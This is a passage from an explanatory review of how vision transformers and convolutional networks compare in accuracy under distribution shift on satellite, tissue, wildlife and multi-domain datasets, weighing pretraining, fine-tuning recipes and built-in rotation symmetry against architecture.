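| ViT-B/16 | 64.1%, 33.5% | 66.4%, 35.9% | 65.0%, 34.4% | 65.7%, 34.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 66.3%, 39.7% | 68.8%, 38.4% | 67.4%, 38.2% | 66.0%, 38.1% |
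| BiT ResNet-50 | 64.6%, 34.1% | 65.1%, 33.8% | 64.8%, 35.0% | 63.6%, 33.6% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 66.0%, 38.0% | 67.0%, 37.0% | 65.9%, 36.0% | 66.3%, 36.4% |

ConvNeXt-B is clearly more accurate than the ViT under shift. In the last column, their clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, but ConvNeXt-B leads by 3.5 points under shift. Even its lowest shifted score is above the ViT's highest. The older ResNets are closer to the ViT, and ResNet-50 is about level with it under shift where their clean accuracies match.

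On ImageNet, ConvNeXt only matched a well-trained ViT. Its lead on FMoW may be partly due to pretraining, which used Mixup and other heavy augmentation for this ConvNeXt. Chance is a less likely explanation. Kumar and colleagues repeated their runs three times only for CLIP's ViT-B/16, not for the networks in the table. The 90% confidence intervals for its shifted FMoW accuracy were between ±0.3 and ±1.1 points.

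On Camelyon17, the ranking depends on how the networks were fine-tuned. These are the accuracies on tissue from a new hospital:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | SGD, early layers frozen | Frozen, no momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.6% | 87.9% | 93.7% | 87.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.0% | 89.5% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 89.3% | 89.7% | 95.5% | 95.9% |

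With plain SGD, the ViT ranks first and ConvNeXt last, but they swap places with the method in the last column. Clean accuracy is between 99.3% and 99.7% in all 16 cases, so it doesn't predict this change, and matching models on it is easy but of very little use. A study that used only one of these methods could have reported a lead of 9.6 points for the ViT or 8.5 points for ConvNeXt.

Kumar and colleagues traced much of the sensitivity to a mismatch between the optimizers used for pretraining and fine-tuning. After ViT and ConvNeXt are pretrained with AdamW, their first layers have much larger gradients than the rest of the network, and fine-tuning with SGD changes those layers too much. To test whether architecture was responsible, the team pretrained the same ResNet once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the AdamW version developed the large gradients, and it did worse under shift when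 fine-tuned with SGD. Changes to the architecture had smaller effects. Someone who had only compared ConvNeXt with BiT could easily have attributed the sensitivity to architecture.

### Animals at new camera sites

On iWildCam, pretraining matters a lot, but there is little sign that the choice of model family does. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) plots clean against shifted macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, for AlexNet, ResNets, DenseNets and other CNNs. Whatever their architecture, networks trained from scratch scatter around one line and networks pretrained on ImageNet scatter around a higher one, so pretraining adds effective robustness.

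The team then varied the number and content of the pretraining images. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, gave a clear gain over training from scratch, while 5,000 gave almost none. The content mattered little. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 object categories gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 animal categories, even though the target task includes only animals.

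Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several CLIP models, including two ResNet-50s trained on 15 million captioned images each and three of OpenAI's ViTs trained on 400 million. All of them fell on the same line as the ImageNet-pretrained CNNs. Web training had helped greatly on ImageNet-R, but fine-tuning may have removed that advantage here, as it partly did on ImageNet. The team calls the CLIP experiments preliminary, and none of them included a ViT pretrained on ImageNet, so they are modest evidence about architecture.

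Better evidence comes from Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They fitted one line to ResNets and ViTs together, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. On iWildCam, the line accounts for 96% of the variation and misses by 1.5 points on average. The fit is close partly because the accuracies span a wide range, since the networks were trained on between 1% and 100% of the labelled photographs. Still, a large gap between the two families would have prevented such a close fit. On Camelyon17, the line accounts for only 50% of the variation and misses by 3.4 points, so effective robustness is much less informative there.

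### When labelled images are scarce

A hospital or a wildlife project may have only a few thousand labelled images. Singh and colleagues therefore trained on 1,370 to 25,931 photographs from iWildCam and 3,000 to 30,000 tissue images from Camelyon17. They froze each pretrained network and trained a classifier on its features.

Among networks of about ResNet-50's size, ViTs with self-supervised pretraining generally did better than CNNs, both on clean images and under shift. This gives transformers a practical advantage when labels are scarce. But much of their lead under shift could reflect their higher accuracy on clean images.

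The pretraining method also makes a large difference within the ViTs. MSN and DINO in this table are self-supervised methods, which teach a network to give matching outputs for different views of an image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under shift, averaged over the three smaller amounts of labelled data:

| Network and pretraining | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S, MSN on ImageNet-1K | 26.4%, 20.0% | 83.6%, 75.7% |
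| ViT-S, DINO on ImageNet-1K | 24.8%, 19.8% | 88.1%, 85.1% |
| ViT-B, DINO on ImageNet-1K | 27.4%, 19.8% | 86.9%, 84.3% |
| ViT-B, labels of ImageNet-1K | 22.3%, 18.6% | 83.4%, 83.2% |
| ViT-B, labels of ImageNet-21K | 16.8%, 16.9% | 85.2%, 81.1% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 23.8%, 19.1% | 84.9%, 77.3% |

On Camelyon17, replacing MSN with DINO raises the same small ViT's accuracy under shift by 9.4 points. The models in the last two rows have the same architecture and nearly equal clean accuracy, but their accuracy at the new hospital differs by 3.8 points.

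The usual benefit of more pretraining data also reverses. The ViT-B trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K does worse under shift on both datasets than the one trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about a tenth as many images, though the two probably also had different training recipes. CLIP is strong on ImageNet's shifts but does worse than DINO on both of these datasets. Without fine-tuning, it scores 51.6% on tissue from the new hospital, where guessing would give 50%.

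### Averages over many datasets

Research on moving models between domains has often not compared architectures. It has typically used ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, as Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*. Two large studies tested a wider range of architectures.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures. They tested them on 172 pairs of datasets, where a network learns from one dataset and faces another with the same classes. These are average accuracies for six of the architectures:

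| Network | Clean | Under shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT | 89.9% | 63.6% |
| Swin | 88.9% | 62.9% |
| ViT-B | 87.6% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 59.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 59.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 85.5% | 55.7% |

ViT-B and ResNet-50 have equal clean accuracy, and ViT-B scores 2.2 points higher under shift. That lead may not come from the architecture, because ViT-B is more than three times as large and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. DeiT had no such extra data. From DenseNet-169 to ResNet-50, accuracy under shift rises by about 1.8 points for each point of clean accuracy. Extending that trend to DeiT's clean accuracy predicts 63.5% under shift, almost exactly what DeiT scores. Two CNNs give only a very rough trend line, but DeiT's higher clean accuracy is enough to explain its lead over them.

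Wenzel and colleagues warn that differences in pretraining prevent a definite conclusion about architecture. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds, and none of their nine architectures is a ConvNeXt. The average is also weak evidence about hospital or satellite data, because each WILDS dataset supplies only one shifted test set to the 172 pairs.

Their plots show why an average can mislead. On some pairs, accuracy under shift rose steadily with clean accuracy, as it does on ImageNetV2. On others, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy performed very differently under shift. On the rest, all networks failed or there was no visible pattern. They never found that higher clean accuracy systematically went with lower accuracy under shift.

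In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks, including ConvNeXts, on Camelyon17 and on four collections that mix photographs with drawings or combine photographs from several sources. At similar sizes, ViT and ConvNeXt both tended to beat ResNet and EfficientNet under shift. As on ImageNet, the difference was between newer and older designs rather than between attention and convolution. Larger networks and more pretraining data helped in almost every family.

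These choices can matter more than special training methods. On DomainNet, the best such method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.4% to 59.5%, while an ordinarily trained ViT-L with ImageNet-21K pretraining reached 77.8%. The two networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the gap shows the value of a better pretrained network but doesn't show that transformers are better. Naganuma and colleagues also tested on only one shifted domain per dataset, and a different domain might change the ranking.

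They ran three random seeds and report that the choice of seed had a negligible effect on their results. The effect can be larger. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on DomainNet's sketches and tested it on photographs, the 90% interval was ±18 points with SGD and ±1.1 with AdamW. A single run can therefore be adequate or nearly useless, depending on the fine-tuning recipe.

### Does robustness on ImageNet carry over?

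Wenzel and colleagues found that clean ImageNet accuracy helped predict which fine-tuned networks would do well under shift, but that scores on ImageNet's shifted test sets, such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, added hardly anything to the prediction. They therefore saw little reason to choose a network for a new task by its scores on those test sets.

Errors on synthetic corruptions predicted errors under natural shift no better. The team corrupted the clean test images of each new task and compared the resulting errors with those on the shifted dataset. The average rank correlation was 0.44, but it fell to 0.01 after they controlled for clean accuracy. The lead that transformers often have on ImageNet-C is therefore a poor reason to expect them to lead on images from a new hospital.

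The results of Naganuma and colleagues support the same conclusion. EfficientNets did worse on the new datasets than their ImageNet accuracy suggested, perhaps because an automatic search had tuned their design to ImageNet. ResNets trained with the A1 to A3 recipes of Wightman and colleagues had much higher ImageNet accuracy than ResNets trained with the original recipe, but often did worse on the new datasets. Both the EfficientNets and the retrained ResNets had followed the normal trend on ImageNet-A and the other ImageNet shifts. A recipe that raises ImageNet accuracy can therefore make a network a worse starting point for other datasets, and a comparison confined to ImageNet and its shifts would miss this.

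### Building in a symmetry

Architecture could still matter if its assumptions suit the task. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) proves that a network is more robust if its architecture aligns with the relations that stay the same under the shift. The network is less robust if its architecture aligns with relations that hold only by accident in the training data, so the best architecture would depend on the shift.

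*Benefit of Structured Representations*, the November 2026 study of a ConvNeXt with built-in rotation symmetry, is a good test within one family. Each layer applies the same filters in four orientations, which cuts the number of parameters from 50 million to 8 million. The question is whether it gained more under shift than on images from the training source. The table gives its lead over an ordinary ConvNeXt, in percentage points, when both learned from scratch:

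| Training data | Shifted test data | Lead on the source | Lead under shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Pets | dogs from another collection | +15.22 | +15.26 |
| PCam (tissue) | Camelyon17 | +1.84 | +2.25 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 | +2.74 | +1.49 |

The lead mostly did not grow under the shift. It is practically the same on pets, slightly larger on tissue and smaller on scenes. On tissue, the standard deviation across three seeds is about half a point for each network on the source data, so the extra 0.4 points could easily be chance. The symmetry made the network more accurate, and most of that gain remained under the shift, but there is no clear sign of added effective robustness. A 15-point gain on new dogs is still valuable to someone with a small dataset. Randomly rotating the training images to teach an ordinary ConvNeXt the same symmetry did not work, and lowered its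 clean accuracy by an average of 7.7 points over nine datasets.

The benefit depends on how many training images, N, are available. Across the nine datasets, the gain in clean accuracy roughly follows

$$\Delta(N)=52.74-9.72\,\log_{10}N$$

This gives an advantage of about 14 points for 10,000 images, 4 points for 100,000 and none at around 267,000. After pretraining on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt was instead more accurate, by 2.8 points on average. Its lead on ImageNetV2 fits that pattern. Most people who work with WILDS data start from pretrained networks, so they would probably gain little from the symmetry.

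Adding rotation symmetry raised clean accuracy by almost as much for a transformer as for ConvNeXt. When both were trained from scratch, a rotation-symmetric counterpart of CvT-13, a vision transformer that uses some convolutions, scored 10.5 points higher on average than CvT-13 itself. The gain for ConvNeXt was 10.3 points. The two ordinary networks differed by only 1.5 points on average, with 57.3% for ConvNeXt and 55.8% for CvT-13, although ConvNeXt is larger. With little data and no pretraining, the symmetry mattered far more for clean accuracy than the choice between these two networks.
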